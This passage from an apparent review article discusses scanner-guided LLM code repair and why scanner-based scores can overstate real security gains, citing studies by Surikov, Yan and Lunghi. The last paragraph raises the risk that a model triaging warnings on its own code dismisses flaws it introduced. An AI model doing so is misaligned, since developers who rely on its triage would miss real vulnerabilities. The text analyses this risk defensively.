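When the model received only the reviewer's findings, scanner findings per program fell by 42%, from 1.34 to 0.78. When it also received the scanners' initial findings, they fell by 57%. The extra reduction is partly circular, because the model was told about the problems that the same scanners would count afterwards. Surikov didn't test whether the repaired programs worked, so deleting a feature could count as a successful repair. Between 15% and 22% of repairs introduced a type of finding that the original program did not have. A team that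 repairs code automatically therefore needs to scan and test the repaired code.

Yan and colleagues also used CodeQL both to guide repairs and to score them. After GPT-4o received CodeQL's findings, the share of its programs that CodeQL flagged on the first benchmark fell from 18.0% to 6.8%. It fell to 3.7% when the feedback also explained each problem and how to fix it. On the second benchmark, five of the eight models showed no improvement with either kind of feedback.

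Lunghi and colleagues measured how misleading this kind of scoring can be. On RiskyPy, they compared four analyser-guided methods with ordinary generation for each of three models. In all 12 comparisons, guidance significantly increased the share of working programs that the analysers passed. When scored by a separate language-model judge, which the researchers had checked against two human experts, secure and working code increased significantly in only two. The reductions in Surikov's pipeline could therefore be much larger than the real improvement in security.

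A pipeline can also use the model to sort the scanner's warnings before a developer sees them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that industrial systems of this kind remove most false alarms while keeping high recall, and that general-purpose coding agents can also remove most false alarms but may discard real vulnerabilities. If the model that wrote the code also sorts the warnings, it could dismiss a flaw the scanner caught for the same reason it introduced the flaw. A team can limit this risk by having the model rank warnings instead of deleting them, and by requiring a test or a person to confirm the model's judgment before it dismisses a serious one.
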